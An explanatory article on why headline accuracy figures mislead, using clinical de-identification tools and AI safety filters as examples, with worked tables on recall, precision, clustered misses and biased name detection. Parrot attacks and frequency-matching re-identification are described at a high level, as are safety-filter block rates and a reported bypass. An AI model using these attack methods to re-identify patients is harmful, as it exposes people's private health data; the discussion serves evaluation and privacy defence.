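# What a 95 Percent Accuracy Claim Leaves Out: De-identification, AI Safety Filters and Error Reporting

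## What an accuracy percentage measures and what a compliance claim needs

De-identification means removing or altering details in a record so that nobody can reasonably tie it to the person it describes. Hospitals do this, often with software, before they share patient notes with researchers. AI companies have a related sorting problem. They want to pick out and refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or hacking, from among many ordinary ones. In both fields, developers test a system on examples that people have already labelled, called the gold standard, and count how often the system agrees with the labels. One percentage from such a test, the headline figure, may then be used in place of the whole result in advertising and in claims of legal compliance.

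Suppose a vendor announces that its redaction tool removes 95% of identifiers from medical notes, and an AI developer announces that its model refuses 95% of harmful requests. From either claim, a reader can infer little more than that the system missed one in twenty of the things it should have caught on the developer's own test. A tool that blacked out every word would remove 100% of identifiers, and a model that refused every request would refuse 100% of the harmful ones, so neither figure shows how much harmless material was also removed or refused. The reader also can't tell how many patients the remaining 5% of identifiers belong to, or whether the test requests resembled those of a determined attacker. If the vendor had written "95% accurate" instead, the reader would know even less, because a tool can reach that score without catching anything.

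### Four outcomes, five percentages

In a hypothetical clinical note of 1,000 words, 40 words identify the patient. A redaction tool removes 50 words, of which 38 are identifiers and 12 are harmless.

| | Tool removes the word | Tool leaves the word |
|---|---|---|
| Word identifies the patient | 38 correct removals (true positives, TP) | 2 misses (false negatives, FN) |
| Word is harmless | 12 false alarms (false positives, FP) | 948 correctly kept (true negatives, TN) |

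A miss is an identifier that stays in the text or, for a safety system, a harmful request that gets through. A false alarm is harmless content that the system removed or blocked. The usual measures are ratios of four counts: misses, false alarms, harmful content or identifiers correctly caught, and harmless content correctly left alone.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | In this note |
|---|---|---|---|
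| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that were correct | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 986/1,000 = 98.6% |
| Recall | Share of identifiers that the tool removed | TP / (TP + FN) | 38/40 = 95% |
| Precision | Share of removed words that were identifiers | TP / (TP + FP) | 38/50 = 76% |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless words that the tool removed | FP / (FP + TN) | 12/960 = 1.25% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R) | 2PR / (P + R) | 84.4% |

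A vendor could truthfully report any of the five figures. F1 is closer than a simple average to the lower of precision and recall, so it is harder to inflate. But it weights the two equally, and a leaked surname and a needlessly removed adverb seldom do equal harm.

Unlike the other measures, accuracy counts both the identifiers a tool removed and the harmless words it left alone as successes. Of the 986 correct decisions here, 948 were harmless words left alone. A tool that removed nothing from this note would be right about all 960 harmless words and score 96%, with a recall of zero. De-identification researchers have long had better measures. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, from 2008, lists recall, precision and "fall-out", another name for the false alarm rate, as the field's usual measures, but many recent papers still report accuracy.

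### Accuracy when the target is rare

*Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) surveys the research that uses generative language models for de-identification and reports its own tests of eight tool configurations. One of the two test sets was a sample of 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a large public collection of hospital records. In MIMIC-III, placeholders replace the real identifiers, so the researchers filled them with invented names, dates and numbers and checked which ones each tool found. They counted by token, which is a word or part of a word.

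Presidio is Microsoft's open-source tool for detecting personal details, and Deidentify is a library that combines a neural tagger with hand-written rules. ClinicalBERT is a language model pretrained on clinical text, and Llama 3.3 is a general-purpose generative model that the researchers instructed with a prompt. The "modified" versions have rules adjusted to the identifiers in the test.

| Tool, on MIMIC-III | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | Identifier tokens missed |
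|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 28,252 |
| Modified Presidio | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 34,674 |
| Deidentify | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 23,921 |
| Modified Deidentify | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 23,872 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 7,137 |
| Modified ClinicalBERT | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 7,009 |
| ClinicalBERT + Presidio | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 8,291 |
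| Llama 3.3 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 8,861 |

Aghakasiri and colleagues describe every model's accuracy as in the high 90s, but their table gives unmodified Presidio 0.92. Seven of the eight accuracy scores fall between 0.98 and 0.99, while recall runs from 0.75 to 0.95 and precision from 0.34 to 0.89. Accuracy stays high because identifiers are rare. They made up about 142,000 of some 3.05 million tokens, or 4.7%, so a tool that removed nothing would have scored 95.3%. Unmodified Presidio found four-fifths of the identifiers but scored lower than that. Llama 3.3 and modified Presidio were both 98.1% accurate, but modified Presidio left almost four times as many identifier tokens in the text.

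At least two of the surveyed papers reported only accuracy. Recall can be much lower than accuracy. In a test of GPT-4 on 100 discharge summaries, Altalla' and colleagues measured an accuracy of 99.11% but a recall of 83.18%, which means that about one identifier in six remained in the text.

This problem gets worse as the target gets rarer. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* describes a test on 5,042 reports from the Yellow Card scheme, through which people in the UK report suspected side effects of medicines. Only 179 tokens in the reports were names, against 263,272 that were not. The tool caught 87% of the names, yet its accuracy works out at about 99.94%, barely above the 99.93% that a tool that did nothing would have scored. Precision was 55%, so nearly half of what the tool flagged was not a name, even though the false alarm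 rate was just 0.05%.

False alarms matter in de-identification because researchers want the notes for their medical content. Aghakasiri and colleagues drew 500 wrongly removed tokens for each of three tools on each test set and had a computer scientist and a physician judge each one. On MIMIC-III, 252 of Llama 3.3's 500 removals altered clinically relevant information, as did 444 of Deidentify's, and physicians rated most of those changes as serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. None of the five measures distinguishes between a false alarm that deletes "stop" from "stop smoking" and one that deletes a stray "the".

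Some of these scores also depend on how strictly one counts removals. The researchers first counted an identifier token as removed if the tool changed any part of it. When they required the tool to catch the whole token, recall for ClinicalBERT combined with Presidio fell from 0.94 to 0.78, while accuracy stayed at 0.98.

Some of the tools perform well, but accuracy cannot distinguish them from mediocre ones. ClinicalBERT did well on every measure, although its earlier training included MIMIC data, which may have raised its scores. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026), models of the same family reached 0.99 on both precision and recall after further training on 1,000 MIMIC-III summaries.

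### What the law asks of a de-identified record

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) restricts what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with health information that identifies a patient. Once a record qualifies as de-identified, the rule no longer limits its use or disclosure, so an institution can release it for research or policy work. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which administers the rule, describes two ways to de-identify records.

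Under Safe Harbor, the institution removes 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs, most places smaller than a state and all dates more precise than a year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical training finds a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify an individual from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the analysis.

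Neither route contains an accuracy score. Safe Harbor is a list of things to remove, with no stated share that may stay behind, and HHS declines to put a number on "very small", because the risk depends on who receives the data and what else they can get hold of. A finding for one dataset in one setting may not hold for the same dataset in another. The department also concedes that properly de-identified data keeps some risk, so the standard is not perfection either. (How courts and regulators apply these tests is a later matter.)

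### Safety filters and trained refusals

AI developers have two main ways to stop a model from helping with something dangerous. They can train the model to decline, or they can add a safety filter, a separate classifier that checks requests or answers and blocks the ones it scores as harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's filters as smaller AI systems that work alongside the model's trained refusals. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably benign. This "safety margin" causes more false alarms but fewer misses. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new filter against one reported way around its safeguards and announced that the filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It said the filter also flags harmless coding requests more often, but didn't give a rate.

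The same model can ship with different filters, which can change its refusal rate. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable has extra safeguards for general release, while Mythos has looser ones for vetted users, so a refusal rate measured on one doesn't apply to the other.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured the two layers separately. They used Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgment, to screen prompts sent to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The prompts included 720 harmful ones and 250 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as a question about how to choke an opponent in judo. On its own, the language model refused 193 of the harmful prompts and answered 527. With screening, Jev blocked 698 of them, and the language model refused another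 5 and answered the remaining 17. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3 to 27.

Those counts fill a two-by-two table like the one for the clinical note, and give an accuracy of 95.5%, a recall of 97.6%, a precision of 96.3% and a false alarm rate of 10.8%. The researchers also tested a more lenient arrangement, in which Jev let borderline prompts through and checked the answers instead. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 94.8%, but misses rose from 17 to 40 and false alarms fell from 27 to 10. A developer worried about weapons and one running a health helpline would choose differently between the two arrangements, and the accuracy figures are too close to help either of them decide.

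Two features of the test limit what we can conclude from these numbers. About three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 74%. Ordinary traffic has a very different mix. The test also counted a prompt as "answered" whenever there was no block or recognisable refusal, even if the answer was harmless. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that 6 were harmless.

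### From a test score to a claim about people

An accuracy score depends on both the system and the test set. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free model that masks personal details in text, scored an F1 of 96% on a synthetic benchmark, with 94.04% precision and 98.04% recall. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) also reported 79.5% recall and 41.4% precision, without further training, on a different dataset of synthetic legal questions and medical consultations.

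Part of that drop comes from differences in definitions. The second dataset counts only the question's author as someone to protect, so every other person's name that the tool masked counted as a false alarm. It also contains unusual kinds of account number, which the tool tended to miss. Training the tool on a tenth of that dataset's training examples brought F1 back above 96%. A hospital or law firm would still have to label its own documents to find out how well the tool performs on them. OpenAI itself warns against treating the tool as "an anonymization, compliance, or safety guarantee".

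Even on the right kind of text, an average may not show whom the errors affect. *PSA*, a forum post on how alignment researchers report their classifiers' performance, borrows an example from work on privacy attacks. One attack extracts a sensitive fact, correctly and with confidence, about 1 person in 1,000 and does no better than chance on everyone else. Another does slightly better than chance on everyone. The two can have the same score on a common summary measure, but only the first is a strong attack.

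A hospital that calls its notes de-identified is making a compliance claim about each patient in them and whoever will read them. If a patient's name stays in, removing identifiers elsewhere does not protect that patient. Similarly, an AI developer that calls its model safe is making a claim about how it behaves for whoever uses it, but a refusal rate is an average over prompts the developer chose. To judge whether the percentage supports the claim, either of them would need to know how the misses are spread over records and people, what a reader could work out from the remaining text, and how the system performs on the inputs it receives in actual use.

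## How missed identifiers add up to exposed records

A tool's recall depends on whether researchers count words, identifiers, notes or patients. Suppose a hospital releases ten notes, two for each of five patients. Every note contains 20 identifiers, each two words long, such as a first name and a surname. The hospital's tool removes all the identifying words except one word in each of ten identifiers. Those ten identifiers are in six notes, which belong to four of the patients.

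| Unit of counting | Total | Free of misses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in identifiers | 400 | 390 | 97.5% |
| Identifiers | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Notes | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Patients | 5 | 1 | 20% |

All four scores are correct, and a vendor that doesn't say what unit it counted can report the highest. Some researchers avoid this problem by reporting several scores. The evaluation of *Morpheus* (2026), a de-identification engine for Greek clinical notes, gives the share of identifier words removed, the share of identifiers removed completely, and the share of notes with at least one identifier remaining.

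In the 2008 study of nursing notes, *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, the software left 78 identifiers in 1,836 notes totaling 296,400 words, or fewer than three per 10,000 words. Its estimated recall was 0.94, so it missed about one identifier in seventeen. Even if every miss fell in a different note, 95.8% of the notes had no missed identifiers. That share is high because the notes held few identifiers. At a recall of 0.94, 78 misses imply about 1,300 identifiers, or fewer than one per note. In longer documents, the share with no missed identifiers can be far below the recall.

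### The chance that a document is clean

If a tool with recall r is equally likely to catch every identifier, and one miss doesn't make another more or less likely, it will catch all n identifiers in a document with probability rⁿ. At 95% recall, the chance of catching all 20 identifiers in a document is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Almost two-thirds of such documents would still contain at least one identifier.

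| Recall | Clean documents, 5 identifiers each | 20 identifiers each | 55 identifiers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 6% |
| 96% | 82% | 44% | 11% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 58% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

Fifty-five identifiers is about the average that researchers found in notes from Texas Children's Hospital. To find the recall that would leave 95% of such notes clean, we solve r⁵⁵ = 0.95, which gives 99.9%. A tool with 96% recall misses one identifier in 25, and it would have to miss only about one in 1,070. (Someone who can try an AI model's safeguards again and again benefits from the same arithmetic, a subject for later.)

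Other kinds of document fall between these extremes. *LeakageBench* (2026), a test of redaction on images of documents, contains 11,954 identifiers on 500 pages, or about 24 a page. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026), the test documents average about 30 sensitive values in Russian and 26 in English, while the short texts have about one each. The researchers report recall next to the share of leaking documents because that share rises with document length even when recall stays the same. A vendor can therefore lower its share of leaking documents by testing on shorter ones.

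Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, applied this calculation to real hospital records. They counted only "critical" identifiers, such as a patient's name, telephone number or medical record number, any one of which could identify the patient. Documents from the University of Alabama at Birmingham contained 388.5 of these on average. In 1,000 simulations of a tool with 99.9% recall, which misses one identifier in a thousand, 27.1% of the documents still leaked a critical identifier.

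The formula predicts a 32% chance that a document of average length has at least one missed identifier. The simulated figure is lower because the documents ranged from 2 to 2,545 critical identifiers, and most of the many shorter ones had none missed. The exposure rate is higher when counted by patient, since each patient had many documents. The median patient had 985 critical identifiers, which by the formula gives a 63% chance that at least one is missed. But in a set of discharge summaries from MIMIC, with 6.8 critical identifiers each, the same miss rate would expose fewer than 1% of documents.

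### When misses cluster

Real misses aren't independent. A tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time it occurs, and one that can't parse a particular form may miss everything on it. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* resamples whole documents instead of single values when it estimates the uncertainty in its recall, because values in the same document tend to be caught or missed together.

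Clustering changes how many documents have missed identifiers, but not the average number of misses. If 100 notes contain 20 identifiers each, a tool with 95% recall misses 100 identifiers in all.

| How the 100 misses fall | Clean notes | Average misses in each leaking note |
|---|---|---|
| One in every note | 0 | 1 |
| Independently | 36 | 1.6 |
| Recall of 99% in 90 notes and 59% in the other 10 | 74 | 3.8 |
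| All 20 identifiers in each of five notes | 95 | 20 |

If every document contains n identifiers, the share of clean documents, those with no missed identifiers, can be as low as 1 − n(1 − r), or zero if that is negative, and as high as r. Here the range is 0 to 95%. Assuming that misses are independent gives a useful first estimate, but finding the real figure requires counting the clean documents.

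More clean notes don't always mean less harm. In the third row, the ten difficult notes have about eight surviving identifiers each, and a reader who finds a name, a birth date and a telephone number together can easily identify the patient. When misses are scattered, many notes may expose only a first name or a date. But if a hospital knows that its misses cluster, which the average alone doesn't show, it can look for the cause and hold back the affected notes.

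### One surviving mention

A name usually occurs more than once in a document. If a tool masks three of four mentions of a patient's name, its recall on those mentions is 75%, but anyone can still read the name. The unmasked mention may also reveal whom the masked ones refer to, since a reader can often tell from context that all four refer to the same person.

*The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) presents a scoring method designed to address this problem. The benchmark consists of 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In each judgment, annotators marked what somebody would have to mask to conceal one particular person, rather than every name and place. They also linked different mentions of the same entity, such as "John Howard" and "Mr. J. Howard". An entity counts as protected only if the tool masks every mention of it in the document.

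The benchmark scores direct identifiers, such as full names and case numbers, separately from quasi-identifiers, details such as a nationality or an employer that identify someone only in combination. Three systems produced these results on the test judgments:

| System | Conventional recall | Direct identifiers fully masked | Quasi-identifiers fully masked | Conventional precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
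| General-purpose name finder | 0.906 | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.441 |
| Presidio | 0.707 | 0.460 | 0.758 | 0.761 |
| Longformer, trained on the benchmark | 0.919 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.836 |

Presidio had a conventional recall of 0.707 but protected fewer than half of the direct identifiers. It missed all the court case numbers, which it was not designed to find. These numbers are public and identify the applicant, so masking the applicant's name gave little protection. The recall figure obscured this failure because it averaged direct identifiers together with quasi-identifiers, which are much more common. The general-purpose name finder masked the case numbers only because they happened to fit its category for long numbers. It also masked so much else that more than half of its removals were unnecessary.

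The general-purpose tool and Longformer had almost the same conventional recall, but only Longformer masked every direct identifier. Even then, the judgments weren't anonymous, because one in twelve quasi-identifiers remained readable. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) also found that a language model can correctly guess some masked details.

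### Hiding the misses among fakes

So far we have counted every missed identifier as an exposure. The main objection is that a miss matters only if a reader can recognise it. If a tool replaces the names it finds with "[NAME]", any name still in the text is obviously real. If it replaces them with realistic fakes, a reader who sees "Sandy" can't easily tell whether the name is real. De-identification researchers call this "hiding in plain sight". *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* reports that Stanford Medicine uses it on clinical notes so that users can't tell original names from replacements when the software misses one.

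In the first pilot, reported in *Hiding in plain sight* (2013), Carrell, Malin and colleagues gave 81 clinical notes to two trained chart abstractors and an informaticist. The fake identifiers in the notes concealed about 90% of the real ones left behind. If this held in general, the researchers calculated, a tool with a recall of 94 to 98% would have an "effective" rate above 99%. At 94% recall, the tool would miss 6% of identifiers, and a reader could spot about a tenth of those, or 0.6% of the total.

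*Resilience of clinical text de-identified with "hiding in plain sight"* (Carrell, Malin and colleagues, 2020) describes a later, harsher test, in which four readers searched 200 documents for leaked identifiers. They found 26.8% of the leaked identifiers, but almost two-thirds of what they flagged as real was fake (a precision of 37.2%). Readers from the institution where the notes originated found 32%, compared with 22% for outsiders. The readers found only 23% of the leaked patient names, but 57% of their guesses at names were right, which may be good enough for an attacker who needs just one patient's name.

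An automated method called a parrot attack found more leaks by imitating the process that produced the released text. In a test on 800 outpatient notes from a health system in Washington State, the attacker labelled everything that looked like an identifier, real or fake, in half of the notes and trained a tagger on the result. The attacker then ran the tagger on the other half and treated the identifiers it missed as suspected leaks, assuming that two similar taggers miss similar things. The suspects included 211 of 310 real leaks (68%) and 191 fakes.

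We can put these detection rates back into the formula. For notes with 55 identifiers and a tool with 96% recall, and again assuming independence, they give:

| Who is looking | Leaked identifiers found | Notes in which the attacker finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, if the tool uses plain placeholders | 100% | 11% |
| Readers in the 2013 pilot | about 10% | 80% |
| Hostile readers in 2020 | 26.8% | 55% |
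| Parrot attack | 68% | 22% |

Fakes therefore help a great deal against a person reading the notes, but much less against someone with a tagger and time to train it. Even with the pilot's optimistic result, a reader could pick out an identifier in one note in five. The last column also overstates what an attacker would gain, because the attacker can't tell which guesses are correct.

Most tools replace a given name with the same fake throughout a document, which keeps the text coherent. But if a tool replaces the patient's name with "Sara" 30 times and misses one "Sandy", Sandy stands out as the likely real name. Osborne and colleagues tested a method that has an even chance, at each mention, of repeating the last fake or drawing a new one. They counted a leak only when the real name survived more often than the most repeated fake. By that standard, at a miss rate of 0.1%, varying the fakes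 reduced the share of documents with a leak from 27.1% to 0.1%.

That result is promising, but it assumes an attacker who relies on how often names repeat. Osborne and colleagues call for tests against parrot attacks and language models, which could use other clues. Their tool also varies the fakes within one document but doesn't coordinate them across a patient's record, so a real name that survives in several documents could stand out. *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) describes newer attacks of both kinds. In one, the attacker runs a separate detector over the released text to find names the defender failed to replace. Another matches how often each fake occurs with how common real names are, so it also works against replaced names.

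Hidden identifiers also remain in the file. HIPAA's Expert Determination route, which is based on risk, can take into account how hard they are to find. Safe Harbor is harder to satisfy because it requires the institution to remove them.

### The Epstein files

Realistic fakes are of little use in public records, because readers need to trust that what they see is genuine. Agencies black out names instead, so readers can tell that any missed name is real. In January 2026 the US Justice Department released more than 3 million pages from its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told ABC News that redaction errors affected "about .001% of all the materials" (Scanlan, 2026, *Deputy AG Blanche defends Epstein files release as survivors slam administration*).

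Blanche didn't specify whether "materials" meant pages, documents or something else. If it meant pages, 0.001% of 3 million is 30. Within days, the department had withdrawn several thousand documents and media files, according to the Associated Press (Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo, 2026, *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files*). Some of those may have contained no error, but lawyers for the victims told a judge that thousands of redaction failures had upended the lives of nearly 100 people. One woman said that 51 entries included her private banking information.

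Salon (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal count of 43 victims' names that the department had left in the files. Some names appeared more than 100 times, so the misses were heavily clustered by person. A percentage of pages would show almost nothing about that clustering.

Redacting a name correctly in one document often failed to protect the person, because other documents still revealed who they were. Associated Press reporters found names that the department had blacked out in one copy of a file and left readable in another. Michigan Public (2026) reported other cases in which a victim's first name appeared in one document and her surname in another, which made her easy to identify. A reviewer who checked either document alone would have found only half of her name. To catch such errors, the department would have had to search the whole release for each victim. It could also have used that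 search to count the people exposed.

The department blamed "technical or human error". Software may soon do more of the redaction. *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* (Dent, September 2026) describes a plan to use AI for requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to ask for government records. Dent warned that agencies might withhold even more as a result. An agency could lower that risk by setting its tool to redact less, but more names would then get through.

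## Which identifiers and whose names are missed

The redaction errors in the Epstein files repeatedly affected the same few dozen people. De-identification software also misses some identifiers and names more often than others, in ways that are partly predictable. A tool that removes nearly every date may leave half of a hospital's internal codes in the text, and one that reliably finds "Emily Davis" may overlook "An Son". Overall recall doesn't show these differences because it averages over them.

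### One hundred notes from a children's hospital

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested de-identification on 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital in Houston. Three trained annotators had labelled 5,322 identifiers in the notes, settling doubtful cases with an oncologist and regulatory staff. The researchers gave eight large language models the notes and a prompt that listed HIPAA's 18 kinds of identifier and asked for the same text with placeholders in place of the identifiers. A partly masked identifier counted as a miss.

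The researchers ran the same notes through two purpose-built tools, Stanford's TiDE and OpenMed PII, and two simpler baselines. TiDE can look up each patient's known details in a list from the hospital, but the researchers switched that off so every system had the same input.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 69.8% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.9% | 61.3% | 0.75 |
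| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% | 0.92 |
| OpenMed PII | 80.1% | 69.4% | 0.74 |
| General name finder plus search patterns | 77.3% | 34.4% | 0.48 |
| TiDE | 75.9% | 80% | 0.78 |
| Search patterns alone | 57.4% | 96.4% | 0.72 |

Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had the best F1 of all the systems. DeepSeek V3.2 missed fewer identifiers but raised 2,264 false alarms to Sonnet's 679, and even DeepSeek missed at least one identifier in about 40% of the notes.

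Dates made up 72.1% of the labels and names another 22.3%. A tool that removed every date and nothing else would have had a recall of 72.1%, within four points of TiDE's. Place names and "other unique IDs" (codes and numbers that fit no other category) together made up only 3.7% of the labels. A tool that missed all of these and caught everything else would have had a recall of 96.3%, slightly higher than Sonnet's.

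The systems did worst on these rare categories. TiDE caught every medical record number but only 65.0% of place names and 15.7% of other unique IDs. Even the best language models found only 50 to 78% of the other unique IDs, and 69 to 99% of the place names.

### How a common category hides a weak one

Overall recall is a weighted average. Each category's recall counts in proportion to the category's share of the labels:

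overall recall = (share₁ × recall₁) + (share₂ × recall₂) + …

The evaluation of *Morpheus*, the engine for Greek clinical notes, gives counts for every category, so we can recalculate its overall figure. We have merged some similar categories here.

| Kind of identifier | Number | Share of all identifiers | Recall | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of care | 1,686 | 21.2% | 96.7% | 55 |
| Addresses | 1,655 | 20.9% | 95.6% | 72 |
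| Birth dates and personal ID numbers | 1,483 | 18.7% | 100% | 0 |
| Telephone numbers | 1,047 | 13.2% | 99.8% | 2 |
| Patient names | 775 | 9.8% | 99.9% | 1 |
| Clinician names, hospital websites and emails | 770 | 9.7% | 100% | 0 |
| Hospital names | 521 | 6.6% | 72.9% | 141 |
| **All** | **7,937** | **100%** | **96.6%** | **271** |

Hospital names made up one in fifteen identifiers but more than half of those Morpheus missed. If Morpheus had missed every hospital name, its overall recall would still have been 91.8%.

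The weak category would still be hidden in an unweighted average, a common remedy that counts rare categories as much as common ones. That average is 96.8% for the eleven original categories, slightly higher than the weighted one, because most of the other categories are at or near 100%. A reader can find the weak category only by checking each category's score.

Researchers disagree about whether a hospital name left in the text counts as a failure. The Morpheus researchers counted it as one but noted that Safe Harbor doesn't require its removal. Palacios and colleagues argue that it falls under Safe Harbor's catch-all for any other unique identifying characteristic, because a named specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of service can together point to one child with cancer. That argument is strong for a small specialist clinic but weaker for a general hospital that sees hundreds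 of thousands of people. The choice also changes the score, since a vendor that left hospital names out of the test could report 98.2% for the same Greek notes with the same text still in them.

### Identifiers that only locals recognise

In one run on the Houston notes, Sonnet missed 211 identifiers. Sixty-one of them were local: 38 abbreviations of institutions, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, 15 names of buildings or facilities, and 8 department or clinic codes. A model given only HIPAA's list can easily mistake "TCH" for a medical abbreviation.

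The researchers therefore named four kinds of local identifier in the prompt, with examples. Sonnet then missed 13 local identifiers, down from 61. Its recall rose from 54.8% to 79.1% on other unique IDs and from 92.8% to 97.1% on names. Overall recall rose by only 1.7 points, from 95.8% to 97.5%, so anyone looking only at that figure would have underestimated the improvement.

Precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7% because the model also removed things like clock times and laboratory values. A third prompt, which added examples of what to leave alone, raised precision to 82.9%, with recall of 96.9%. MiniMax M2.5, however, lost 14 points of recall when given the longer list. The researchers wrote the additions after studying errors in these same notes, so the gains on new notes could be smaller.

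### Errors in the answer key

While comparing systems, the researchers noticed that the models were removing hospital abbreviations, building names and operating-room codes that the annotators had not labelled. The scoring had counted all 414 of these removals as false alarms. A domain expert reviewed 49 of them in context and judged every one to be a real identifier.

An incomplete gold standard makes a thorough tool look less accurate than it is and hides some of a weak tool's errors. If a tool removes an identifier that the gold standard does not label, the scorer counts a false alarm and precision falls. If the tool leaves the identifier in, the scorer counts it as a harmless word correctly kept, so recall does not change.

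To measure the effect, the researchers took ten notes and labelled the confirmed terms everywhere they occurred, which raised the number of identifiers from 1,531 to 1,758. With the prompt that listed only HIPAA's categories, Sonnet's recall on these notes fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. It had caught about 1,490 identifiers by either count, so the drop came from the 227 newly labelled ones, nearly all of which it had left in the text. With the prompt that named local identifiers, recall on the corrected labels was 98.0%. The HIPAA-only prompt had the best F1 on the original labels but not on the corrected ones.

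Palacios and colleagues warn against applying the 12.5-point drop to all 100 notes, because they picked the ten notes where the models and the labels disagreed most. The 49 reviewed items covered only 22 different terms and were not a random sample of the 414, so some of the rest may be false alarms. Because the candidates came from the models' output, any identifier that both the models and the annotators missed is still unlabelled.

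Annotators can agree closely and still miss the same identifiers. The two clinicians who checked the Morpheus notes agreed almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.998, but both were correcting the same machine-made labels, so both could have overlooked an identifier that those labels missed.

According to OpenAI's model card for Privacy Filter, the benchmark behind the filter's headline F1 of 96% was missing about 10,000 labels. A reasoning model identified them by reviewing items that the filter had flagged and the benchmark had not. Human reviewers checked 100 of the model's decisions and agreed with all of them. Leaving the items with missing labels out of the scoring raised precision from 94.0% to 96.8% and F1 to 97.4%.

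Recall stayed at 98%, and this method could hardly have lowered it, since OpenAI looked for missing labels only among the things its filter had already caught. The Houston researchers also began with items that models had flagged, but they then labelled each term wherever it appeared, which exposed misses too. (OpenAI also considered removing wrong labels that the filter had ignored, which would have raised recall. It decided against this because the reviewing model agreed with humans only 85% of the time.)

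### Whose names survive

*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) tested whether de-identification tools miss some people's names more than others by putting different names into the same notes. The study used 16 sets of American names that varied by gender, ethnicity, popularity and the decade in which the name was popular. Names from each set were inserted into 100 templates made from real discharge summaries, ten times per template, which produced 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names. The study then ran nine tools on these notes. Because every set went into the same templates, a consistent difference in recall between sets suggests that the names themselves are the cause.

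For each tool, the researchers report how far the groups' recalls lie, on average, from the recall for all groups together. That number understates the distance between the best-served and worst-served groups. With two groups of equal size, such as male and female names, the distance is exactly twice the average deviation. With three groups it is between 2.25 and 3 times as large, and with four, between 2 and 4 times. Converted in this way, the results are:

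| Tool | Overall recall | Gap by ethnicity (points) | Gap by popularity (points) | Gap by gender (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 97.4% | 1–2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Microsoft | 96.0% | 5–9 | 2–3 | 0.6 |
| NeuroNER | 94.4% | 9–18 | 6–8 | 0.2 |
| Amazon | 92.5% | 4–9 | 7–10 | 1.0 |
| Stanza | 88.1% | 3–6 | 2–3 | 0.4 |
| Google | 86.9% | 5–10 | 3–4 | 1.8 |
| Philter | 79.4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| MIST | 75.1% | 4–9 | 4–5 | 2.6 |
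| spaCy | 62.9% | 3–5 | 6–8 | 0.4 |

The ethnic gaps were statistically significant for every tool except Philter. The three commercial services, from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, found white and Hispanic names more often than Black and Asian ones. NeuroNER, a tool built for de-identification, did especially badly on Asian names. Most tools did worse as names became rarer, but rarity doesn't account for the ethnic gap. Averaged over all nine tools, recall was higher for white Americans' first names that occurred just five times in the 2000s than for moderately common Asian names. Gender made little difference, but where there was a gap, the tools did worse on men's names.

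A tool that finds 98% of one group's names and 89% of another's misses the second group's names more than five times as often, though the gap in recall is only nine points. Equal recall across groups isn't enough either, since Philter had the smallest differences between groups and still missed a fifth of everyone's names.

Names that are also English words were the hardest to find. An Dizon and An Son had the lowest recall, and Cleveland Spikes was slightly higher. The researchers suspected this might explain the ethnic gap, so they repeated the test using only first names with a second meaning, such as Faith, Prince and Young. Recall still differed by ethnicity, and the groups ranked in roughly the same order for most tools.

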